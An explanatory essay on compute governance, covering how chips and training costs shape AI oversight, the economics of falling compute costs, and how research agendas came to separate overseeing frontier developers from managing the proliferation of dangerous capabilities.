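# Frontier Oversight and Proliferation Management in Compute Governance Agendas

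## What is compute governance, and what was it first meant to do?

Compute governance means controlling computing hardware in order to oversee, steer or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" is shorthand for computing power, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Governments already practise compute governance in some forms. Several have paid for public supercomputers so that university researchers can work on AI, and in October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gathered the arguments for going further. It was written by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and much of the later debate uses its vocabulary.

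### Training, inference and weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text, images or other examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. In later, cheaper stages, the developer tunes the model for particular uses or trains it to reason through problems in steps.

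When training ends, the model's weights are saved as a computer file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic. Figures in Sastry and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the time and money a large run requires. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an outside estimate. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second and might average 30% of that over a long run. At that average, one chip would need about 2,100 years for a run of GPT-4's size. A cluster of 20,000 would need 39 days, and renting it at $5.60 per chip per hour would cost a little over $100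 million.

Running one copy of a trained model takes much less compute than training it. Someone who wants a single copy of a large model for one purpose needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A service with millions of users needs thousands, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference, or running models, by 2024.

This is why it matters who holds the weights. Some developers publish them for download. Other people can then run and modify these open-weight models on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall them. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls. Users send it requests through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can monitor users or cut them off. Safeguards are much less reliable on open-weight models. In a 2023 experiment that Sastry and colleagues describe, researchers removed the safety training from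 Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip.

### From the chip factory to the developer

A few companies dominate the production of advanced AI chips. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC of Taiwan relies on those machines and manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Chip design is similarly concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI.

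The chips then go mainly to cloud providers, which install them in data centres and rent out access to them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest holder, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of Google's stock is chips it designs itself.

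Developers come last in the chain. Google DeepMind and other labs inside large companies presumably rely mostly on their parent companies' chips. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, built their models through partnerships with the big cloud companies, although Epoch AI notes reports that both want their own compute. For governments, this means that a handful of firms know, or could find out, who is using chips on the scale a leading model requires.

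### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute governance focuses on compute partly because it matters a great deal to how well models perform. The amount used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010. Sastry and colleagues put the total growth at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, far more than cheaper chips alone could explain. Developers were also spending more and building bigger clusters, because more compute produced better models. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error on its training task (for a language model, predicting the next word) falls as compute, data and model size increase.

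Compute is a fairly coarse proxy for capability, because these scaling laws predict a model's average error well but its particular skills badly. A regulator who knows the FLOP count of a planned model can expect it to be better than its predecessors, but can't tell from that number whether it will be able to write working malware, for example.

The rest of the justification is practical. Sastry and colleagues name four properties: compute is detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. A cluster for training leading models fills buildings the size of several football fields, and in 2024 it could draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Whoever holds a chip can deny it to others, and no one else can use its capacity while they are using it. Chips can also be counted, and their specifications are known. Because few companies make them,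 a rule applied to those companies can reach most of the world's supply, as the American export controls of 2022 did.

Data and algorithms lack most of these properties. Once a researcher publishes a method, others can copy it with almost no effort, and taking the original offline doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people are hard to compare, and controlling them as a state controls goods would conflict with their civil liberties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives nearly the same reasons for basing international verification on compute.

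Outsiders can count chips only approximately. Epoch AI's chip database put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But manufacturers mostly do not disclose exact sales, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes all of the figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. Governments could demand better numbers, but they would still know only where the chips were and who owned them, not what the chips were computing. They could not tell from a satellite image of a data centre whether it was training an AI model or running ordinary business software.

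### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group the ways a government could use such a lever under three capacities. They note that they disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Before October 2023, the US government typically learned of a new model when the public did. An executive order that month required American companies to notify the government of training runs above a set number of operations, and to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters.

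Allocation means distributing compute to influence which AI systems get built and by whom. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme, offers computing power to academics and others who could not pay market prices for it. A government could also offer compute more selectively, for instance to teams that build defences against cyberattacks.

The third capacity, enforcement, is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of rules. The more ambitious proposals would build rules into the chips themselves. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips that exchange data at very high speed, so a manufacturer could design chips that communicate at full speed within a group of authorised size and only slowly with anything outside it. The owner could still use the chips for many other purposes, but could not efficiently join them into a cluster large enough to train a leading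 model. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative, and nobody had shown that they would withstand a determined owner's attempts to bypass them.

### The assumption behind the early work

Most industries face rules on how people sell and use a product. Sastry and colleagues concluded that such rules would not be enough for the most severe risks from AI, and that regulators should also act during training, when a developer still needs a large and conspicuous facility. Rules on use are hard to enforce because inference takes little compute, so copies of a model can run on small amounts of hardware in places that no regulator knows about. Thieves may also take the weights of a closed model and run it themselves. Even a single use could cause disproportionate harm, since a user who obtained the design of a new pathogen could pass it on to anyone.

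A year earlier, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had worked out how inspectors might do this. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) His scheme has several interdependent parts. Software on each data-centre chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and repeat portions of the training to check that each snapshot belongs to a recorded run and that the run broke no rule. Chip-producing countries account for every chip so that no one can build a secret stockpile. Shavit based the scheme on nuclear inspection, because chips can train useful or harmful models much as centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency exists partly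 to verify which the centrifuges are producing.

Shavit acknowledged that the scheme would be useful only as long as developers needed large-scale training for the "most advanced (and thus most dangerous)" models. Much of the early case for compute governance depends on the assumption in parentheses. If the dangerous models are the most advanced ones, and the most advanced ones need the largest training runs, then a regulator can cover the dangerous models by watching the largest runs.

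It remains broadly true that the most advanced models need very large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But it also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use (inference), so the size of the initial run is now a weaker indicator of what the finished system can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training" and argues that oversight should therefore extend to inference.

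The other claim, that the most advanced model and the dangerous model are the same, has a more basic problem. Whether a model is the most advanced depends on what other models exist at the time, while whether it is dangerous depends on what it enables people to do. Shavit's own example is a model that lets criminals find and exploit software flaws automatically. When it first appears, it may well be both the best model in existence and dangerous. Two years later, better models have overtaken it, but it can still exploit the same flaws unless someone has repaired them.

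The early authors knew about these limits. Shavit acknowledged that once a model exists, its weights can be copied undetectably and run on consumer hardware, and that small models can also do serious harm. He set aside the spread of dangerous trained models as a major challenge beyond the scope of his work. Enforcing rules on small-scale computing through hardware would require a state to police its citizens' personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommended leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance altogether. There were good reasons for these exclusions, but they left a class of dangerous models that compute governance would not reach.

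The *frontier* consists of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, together with the few developers able to train them. A model leaves the frontier once enough others surpass it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developers to many actors. Most diffusion is harmless or welcome, as when a hospital or a small firm gains a tool that only a large technology company had before. *Proliferation* is the diffusion of a dangerous capability to actors who may misuse it or handle it carelessly. The word recalls nuclear weapons, but the comparison is imperfect because a developer whose model weights leak still has them, while a state that gives away enriched uranium has less of it.

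Proliferation can happen through theft, open-weight release, or distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. It adds that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier but can speed up the spread of capabilities, even from closed models. Proliferation can also happen without any of these, because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Leading developers can spend the savings on more capable models, which advances the frontier. Meanwhile, more actors can afford to reach the earlier level, and the training runs needed to reach it become too small to stand out.

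## Why do falling training costs create two problems?

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives both examples and examines which developers benefit when costs fall like this. The paper was formally published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in April 2025.

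They argue that falling training costs benefit all developers, letting small ones reach existing capabilities and large ones reach new ones. A government therefore has to deal with old capabilities that many developers have and new capabilities that only a few have, both at the same time.

### From dollars to performance

The reasoning comes from an earlier paper about data. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) considered what would happen if machine learning needed fewer examples to learn a task. Tucker and colleagues agreed only in part with the intuition that this would help firms with little data and expose the data-rich giants to competition. They treated performance as a function of the quantity of data, and assumed that more data always helps but that each extra example helps less beyond some point. An improvement in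 data efficiency then works as though every firm had more data. A firm can use the improvement to reach its old performance with fewer examples (the *access effect*), or to get better performance from the examples it already holds (the *performance effect*).

Pilz and colleagues carried this over from data to money spent on compute. In their model a developer turns dollars into performance in two steps:

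b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the compute budget in operations, and p is the performance of the finished model. The function f_h is hardware price-performance, which determines how many operations a given sum buys. It improves when chips become faster or cheaper. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much performance a developer gets out of those operations. It improves when researchers find better network designs or training methods. Putting one function inside the other gives *compute efficiency*, f_c, which leads straight from dollars to performance:

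p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Since f_h and f_a both rise over time, f_c also rises, and any given sum buys more performance next year than it does this year, which is the performance effect. The access effect follows as long as performance changes smoothly with spending. If $10 million will buy more next year than it buys now, some smaller sum will buy exactly what $10 million buys now. On a graph of performance against spending, the performance effect is the curve's upward shift at a fixed level of spending, and the access effect is its leftward shift at a fixed level of performance.

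Some innovations help only at certain scales of training. Epoch AI points out in an essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that distillation mostly produces an access effect. But DeepSeek's changes to the design of its V3 model should also improve the largest training runs, and so help the leaders.

Pilz and colleagues use *performance* to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as the error that scaling laws predict. A *capability* is something the model can do in the real world, such as solving a programming problem, and it may appear abruptly. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model acquires a given capability once its performance passes a certain level. Nobody knows that level in advance, so the equations cannot predict when a new capability will appear. They are more useful once a leading developer has the capability and its cost is roughly known.

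### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with three kinds of developer. A *large compute investor* spends heavily to advance the frontier. A *secondary actor*, such as a small AI company or a large firm that builds AI tools into its products, can make significant investments but does not try to advance the frontier. A *compute-limited actor* might be an academic, an individual or a small collaborative project. The model assumes at first that each developer's spending stays constant from year to year, that all three get the same efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains itself.

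At first, none of the three can train a model with some new ability, "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, while the secondary actor's models improve but still fall short. After further improvements the secondary actor also reaches X, and later even an individual can afford to train a model with it. By then, the other two have moved well beyond X.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's shorter account of the paper, adds a second and more dangerous ability, Capability Y. By the time the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor has reached Y. A government would learn about Y by inspecting the large investor, but this would do nothing about X, which smaller companies can now reproduce on their own. Defences against X would not necessarily work against Y.

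There are exceptions to this order of events. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, and that such specialised biological models could aid weapons development. Small developers might reach such a capability as early as anyone. If a large investor tests its model poorly, a dangerous capability may also go unnoticed until the model is in wide use, which leaves less time to prepare.

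### How long do the others wait?

A simple calculation gives a sense of the delays involved. Suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $100 million when the capability first appears, and that compute efficiency then grows by a factor g every year. After t years the cost has fallen to $100 million divided by g^t. A developer with a budget of B dollars can afford it after

t = ln(100 million / B) / ln(g)

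years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The factor g combines progress in hardware and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues estimate that hardware price-performance doubles about every two years, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. The more recent *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the chips' performance in a number format common in AI work doubled every 1.43 years and their release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Together, these rates imply that performance per dollar also doubled about every two years.

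The usual figure for algorithms is a threefold gain each year, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this rate with a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Multiplying 3 by 1.41 gives a g of about 4.2.

The threefold figure is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, estimates 16 to 60, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including the later stages of training. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, existing estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and relaxing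 some of those assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It therefore makes sense to run the calculation at several rates.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in compute efficiency (g) | Wait with $5 million | Wait with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 6× | 8.5 | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 60× | 85 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |

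These are illustrations, not forecasts. The budgets are round numbers, and the calculation ignores salaries, failed experiments and the difficulty of running a large cluster. Still, the waits are less sensitive to the speed of progress than one might expect. A twentyfold increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3× to 60×, shortens them only by a factor of about three, because the formula depends on the logarithm of g.

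In every row, the large investor spends 20 times as much as the $5 million developer and 1,000 times as much as the $100,000 one. By the time the $5 million developer reaches Capability X, compute efficiency must have grown twentyfold, so the large investor's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $2 billion at the start. When the $100,000 developer gets there, the equivalent figure is $100 billion. Faster progress brings these moments forward but does not change the size of the leader's compute advantage when they arrive. For a government preparing for Capability X, however, the difference between 2.1 years and 0.7 years could matter a great deal.

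### Ceilings and diminishing returns

A developer with 20 times the compute does not have a model that is 20 times better, and some tasks have a performance ceiling beyond which extra compute adds little or nothing. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so they have little room to improve. The ceiling can also be practical. An application that only has to understand a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. Once the large investor reaches a ceiling, the performance effect brings it little further benefit, while the access effect continues to help everyone else catch up.

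Even without a ceiling, returns usually diminish. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law in which the part of a language model's error that compute can remove is proportional to C^(−0.155), where C is training compute. If that exponent is applied to the slowest case in the table, the gap in error between the large investor and either of the smaller developers shrinks by about 20% a year, although the ratio of their spending stays constant.

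Gundlach and his co-authors consider a leader whose investment grows about 3.6-fold every year, competing with a developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. The leader's model has lower error, and the gap grows at first. With their figures, it peaks a little over three years after the time when $1,000 was enough to train a leading model, then declines towards zero. Using an older scaling law moves the peak to about ten years. They are less sure of the result for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, because their argument assumes that every developer trains on the same fixed body of text. This is a serious limitation, because so much of the improvement in leading models now comes from the later stages of training.

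It is also unclear how much a small gap in error matters. Tucker and colleagues noted this difficulty in 2020. A system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time will complete an average of 99 tasks before its first mistake, while one that is correct 99.9% of the time will complete 999. Accuracy rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the system is ten times better for an owner who needs long runs without mistakes.

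*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written with all three authors from the earlier "meek models" paper, generalizes this observation. It compares a leader with a smaller developer whose effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, as a test score out of 100 does, the gap between the two always closes eventually. If it has no upper limit, then under fairly weak conditions the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Between 10^20 and 10^26 operations, log log C rises by only about 7%.

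The gap between the leader and smaller developers can therefore close on one measure while it widens on another. The share of one-hour programming tasks that a model completes cannot exceed 100%, so smaller developers eventually catch up. The length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate has no obvious limit, so the leader can keep extending its lead. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger engine doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, but it may still beat other engines.

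Dangerous capabilities differ in the same way. If the harm comes from guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a model only needs to be reliable enough, and small developers may eventually be able to train one that is. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, how quickly, and how well the attacker adapts to an active defender. A lead in compute may continue to help the attacker or the defender in these cases. Hacking seems to involve both kinds of harm. It is therefore risky to draw policy conclusions from a single chart of the gap between leading and smaller models. The mathematics also concerns the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues stress that the gap may widen for a long time before it closes.

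A leader may keep its market position after losing most of its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where being slightly faster is enough to win. The first company to enter a market may also have customers who find it costly to switch.

### Rising budgets and secret methods

Large developers have increased their spending. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.41, so spending grows about 3.5-fold a year. In the slowest case above, the large investor would be spending close to $1.4 billion by the time the $5 million developer reached Capability X. That is more than 270 times as much as the smaller developer,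 compared with 20 times if the large investor's spending stayed constant.

The $5 million developer would still wait 2.1 years, however, because the leader's later spending does not appear in the formula. Rising budgets at the top make new capabilities arrive sooner but do not delay the spread of old ones. The smaller developer can shorten its wait by spending more. If it doubled its budget every year, it would reach Capability X after 1.4 years, the same wait as if algorithms were improving sixfold a year.

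Epoch AI argued in its essay that falling training costs would lead companies to spend more on compute, because better algorithms increase what a company can expect to get from a very large training run. It noted that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress. Many commentators predicted in early 2025 that leading companies would instead keep the savings and buy fewer chips, after DeepSeek matched or exceeded Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. But Epoch AI also noted that spending on computers in general grew as prices fell until 2000, then declined as a share of the American economy. If demand for AI became saturated in the same way, leaders might stop expanding, and their advantage would stop growing.

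The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms is also doubtful. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and methods in 2019, but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than they cost outside customers. If algorithms improve threefold a year inside the leading companies but only twofold for everyone else, the $5 million developer waits 2.9 years instead of 2.1, and the $100,000 developer waits 6.6 years instead of 4.8.

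Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such private advantages contribute to performance. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the contribution of compute from that of methods shared across the field and methods specific to one developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Private methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50, with private and shared methods about equally responsible. If that is right, secrecy does more to delay others from matching what the leaders have already done than to extend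 the leaders' advantage. However, the data end in early 2025 and cover little of the recent shift towards models trained to reason.

Small developers may also gain less from a published method than large ones do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced individual innovations in small models and measured how much extra compute each change required. At small scales they could account for a total gain of less than a hundredfold. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the adoption of the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. If so, using a single g for all developers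 overstates what the smallest ones gain.

How much a smaller developer benefits depends on how small it is, and gains were weakest at around 10^15 to 10^16 operations. At the H100 prices and speeds that Sastry and colleagues gave, $100,000 buys about 2 × 10^22 operations, slightly more than the level at which Gundlach and Fogelson's team calculate a gain of over 3,000-fold. Both of the smaller developers in the worked example could therefore have made full use of past improvements, but a student with one chip could not. Future methods might help only in still larger runs. The evidence is limited, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and the results for larger scales are extrapolations.

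### Release and theft of weights

These calculations assume that a developer has to train its own model. If the large investor publishes its weights, the training cost disappears for everyone else. The wait for Capability X then depends on how long the large investor holds the weights back, which may be no time at all, rather than on g or anyone's training budget. Someone who steals the weights also avoids the training cost. Selling access through a programming interface also gives people a capability they could not afford to train, but the seller keeps control of the model.

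The remaining cost is that of running the model, which has been falling faster than the cost of training. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson cautiously assume that the size of model a user can effectively run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year. A tenfold increase in size corresponds to about a hundredfold increase in training compute, since developers normally enlarge the training data along with the model. In their calculations, someone who only wants to run a model therefore catches up with the frontier much sooner than someone who has to train one.

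Publishing a model's weights does not give recipients the means to train more advanced models. If a new capability requires a $1 billion training run, they cannot obtain it until training costs fall or another developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

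## How did research agendas come to separate the two problems?

In autumn 2021, Lennart Heim published a series of posts called *Transformative AI and Compute*. He later co-wrote several of the texts that separate frontier oversight from proliferation, but this series did not yet separate them. Its third part, *Compute governance and conclusions*, describes a field that seemed to agree on the goal of compute governance, "restricting and regulating access to compute resources for less cautious actors", but not on particular policies (Heim, 2021). In other areas of AI governance, Heim saw no clear consensus even on intermediate goals.

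A less cautious actor could be a leading company that neglects safety, or a small group that trains an equally dangerous model several years later. Withholding chips is much more likely to stop the company, because it needs far more of them. Heim did not draw this distinction. He discussed falling hardware prices and better algorithms mainly to forecast how much compute AI developers would have. In the appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, he listed questions for further work and warned that the list was "not a research agenda or anything close to it".

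*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published in July 2023, still treats proliferation as part of the single problem of how governments should regulate the most capable models. It lists proliferation as a difficulty alongside dangerous abilities that appear unexpectedly and misuse of models after release. It also proposes that large developers could use their more advanced models to counter threats from irresponsible or malicious actors, an idea that others would soon treat as a response to proliferation.

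### The "compute governance era"

Shortly before that paper appeared, Heim discussed the limits of compute governance in a three-hour podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Wiblin and Harris (2023) published the transcript as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*.

Heim, who had by then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought governments could oversee large training runs because so few organisations carried them out. He estimated that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. A training run of that size would cost several million dollars. A government could keep a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips and find out who was using large numbers of them.

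Much of this information would come from cloud providers, which know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Heim thought a regulator could already do a lot with these records, even though providers generally cannot see what their customers compute. Netflix, for example, runs on Amazon's servers despite Amazon's competing video service, because it trusts that Amazon cannot see what it runs there. Heim's figures were spoken estimates, and he called it an open question whether governments could enforce such rules.

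Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that any of this would be enough. He said that on current trends, people would be able to train really dangerous models on their home computers in something like ten years. He asked Heim when an individual could train GPT-4 with about $100,000 of hardware, a thousandth of the roughly $100 million OpenAI had needed. Heim assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every year, a rate taken from research on image recognition, and that a dollar would buy twice as much compute every two years. Together, these rates cut the cost about 2.8-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold drop would take 6.6 years. Heim estimated seven to eight years in the conversation. Researchers later estimated that algorithms for language models improve threefold a year, which would shorten the wait to 4.8 years, as in the slowest case in the previous section.

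Heim expected the real wait to be longer. Better algorithms might become harder to find, and the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs. Chip memory was also growing more slowly than processing speed. A data-centre chip held 40 to 80 gigabytes at the time, while a large model needed half a terabyte or more, so an individual would need many chips just to store it.

Wiblin replied that such obstacles make little difference when costs fall exponentially. If training were four times as expensive as they had assumed, people would wait only another year or two. Many organisations could also spend $1 million or $10 million, and on Heim's assumptions they would wait just 4.4 or 2.2 years respectively. Wiblin concluded that the era of compute governance would last five or ten years. After that, governments would have to restrict hardware much more forcefully, keep it in central facilities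 under constant watch, or accept that everyone could obtain such models.

Heim answered that compute governance "buys us a couple of more years", pointing out that the compute used for AI was growing faster than either hardware or algorithms were improving. His answer was mostly about the frontier, while Wiblin had asked about a fixed level of ability. Growth in compute is a good reason to expect the leaders to stay ahead, but it does not delay others in reaching the level of GPT-4.

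Heim connected the two problems by suggesting that, if governments regulate the leading developers, those developers' models might protect everyone else against misused weaker models. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would watch the whole internet and respond to attacks faster than any human could follow, and he found the idea unnerving. Heim thought defence might be more manual. He also expected that most people would not want to cause harm, just as most people who could buy a gun do not want to do terrible things with it. But he did not know whether a future GPT-5 could defend against large numbers of GPT-4s, and called this an interesting research question.

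For most of the interview, the two problems come one after the other. Governments oversee large clusters for as long as that works, and then they need another approach.

### Different tools for different problems

By November 2023, Pilz and colleagues were describing the two problems as simultaneous. Their policy discussion has one heading for the responsibilities of large investors and another for proliferation. A third covers capabilities so dangerous that governments may have to limit who can develop them.

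| Problem | Main tools | Conditions for success |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities at the largest developers | Tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessments, monitoring of large clusters and deployments | The worst risks come from the models that need the most compute |
| Capabilities that many actors can reach | Early warning, controls on other things an attacker needs, defensive use of leading models | There is enough time to prepare, and defence is feasible |
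| Capabilities that strongly favour attackers, or models that nobody can control | Restricted access to weights, joint pauses in development, bans on certain research | Few actors can develop the capability |

Controlling compute becomes less useful as a capability spreads, so Pilz and colleagues turn to the other things an attacker needs. Someone who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still needs DNA and laboratory equipment, so governments can control equipment sales and require DNA manufacturers to screen orders.

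They are cautious about using leading models for defence. The defender's advantage is largest against individuals and smaller against an authoritarian state or an irresponsible company, which could train models much closer to the frontier. If the leaders' models approach a performance ceiling, the gap in quality shrinks, but the leaders can still run many more copies.

Even a large advantage may not help in every field. A very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Defence can also require permissions that people would hesitate to give. A system that protects computer networks might need access to sensitive ones and authority to act without human approval, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

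If defence is impossible or too invasive, governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself. Pilz and colleagues expected that nobody could reliably identify such capabilities in advance, so they recommended preparing the necessary powers early. Leading developers could agree to pause when they encounter something too dangerous, but this would probably work only while few others had the capability. As more developers came within reach of the capability, a long pause would require global coordination and strict oversight of compute. Even then, they wrote, full control "may remain an elusive goal".

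This last proposal brings back compute oversight as a response to proliferation, and the tools overlap elsewhere too. Under the heading on large investors, Pilz and colleagues also suggest that cloud providers verify customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm, which they say is meant to address proliferation. They mention that Amazon's cloud division cut off Parler, a far-right social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A cloud provider could do the same to someone running thousands of copies of a stolen or downloaded model, but not to someone running one copy at home.

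Preparing for proliferation also depends on overseeing the frontier, because governments can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of, and the largest developers usually encounter it first. Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to make those developers assess what might happen when others obtained the same capability, and share what they found. Their separation of the two problems is therefore explicit but incomplete, since they assigned most tools to one problem or the other but relied on the leading developers to warn governments about both.

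### Compute beyond the reach of regulators

Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 that included Heim and Pilz, published their paper three months later. They wrote mainly about what compute governance could achieve, but they also explained how it would become less effective. It works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when developers have to use a large data centre. Better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken the first two conditions, and new training methods could weaken the third by letting developers divide a run among several smaller data centres, which are harder to identify. They concluded that training a model to a given level of performance becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

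A model as good as GPT-4 will take less and less compute to train. Sastry and colleagues think how much this matters depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities are more important. A government concerned with the best models can keep using compute to govern them for as long as larger training runs continue to produce better ones. It could lose that ability sooner if developers learned to train such models on widely scattered machines. This passage explicitly separates the two problems, but it is short and doesn't list tools for each.

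Sastry and colleagues returned to the subject in their conclusion, where they considered a consequence of their advice to leave small-scale computing alone. If governments follow that advice, people will be able to achieve more and more capabilities, including risky ones, with ungoverned compute. The paper's term for this compute, "ungovernable," is a little misleading, because governments would have chosen not to govern some of it.

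They also warned that the line between consumer and AI hardware might blur. Training a model on many linked gaming chips is physically possible, and although it would be less efficient, the difference might not deter a motivated developer. Governments might then have to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

They proposed that society use the more powerful, governable compute to develop defences against the risks from the rest, but did not say who should do this or how. In Appendix B, which lists directions for research, they suggested that compute policy may be about influencing "not whether but *when*" certain capabilities become available, along with who gets them and for what purpose. Society would have to use the extra time to prepare. They asked how accurate this picture was and what policymakers could do to make society more resilient. They also asked whether the capabilities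 that spread would favour attackers or defenders, and whether defenders could counter those capabilities by using highly capable systems or running defensive ones at scale.

These questions fall under one of the appendix's eight headings. The other seven mostly cover compute itself, including how to verify what a data centre is being used for and how to stop developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. One of them covers the limits of scaling, which affect how long the two problems will remain distinct. If past trends continued, training a leading system would cost about 2.2% of American GDP in 2032, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. Developers would pay that much only if the returns were immense. If they stop increasing their budgets long before then, smaller developers will keep up more easily.

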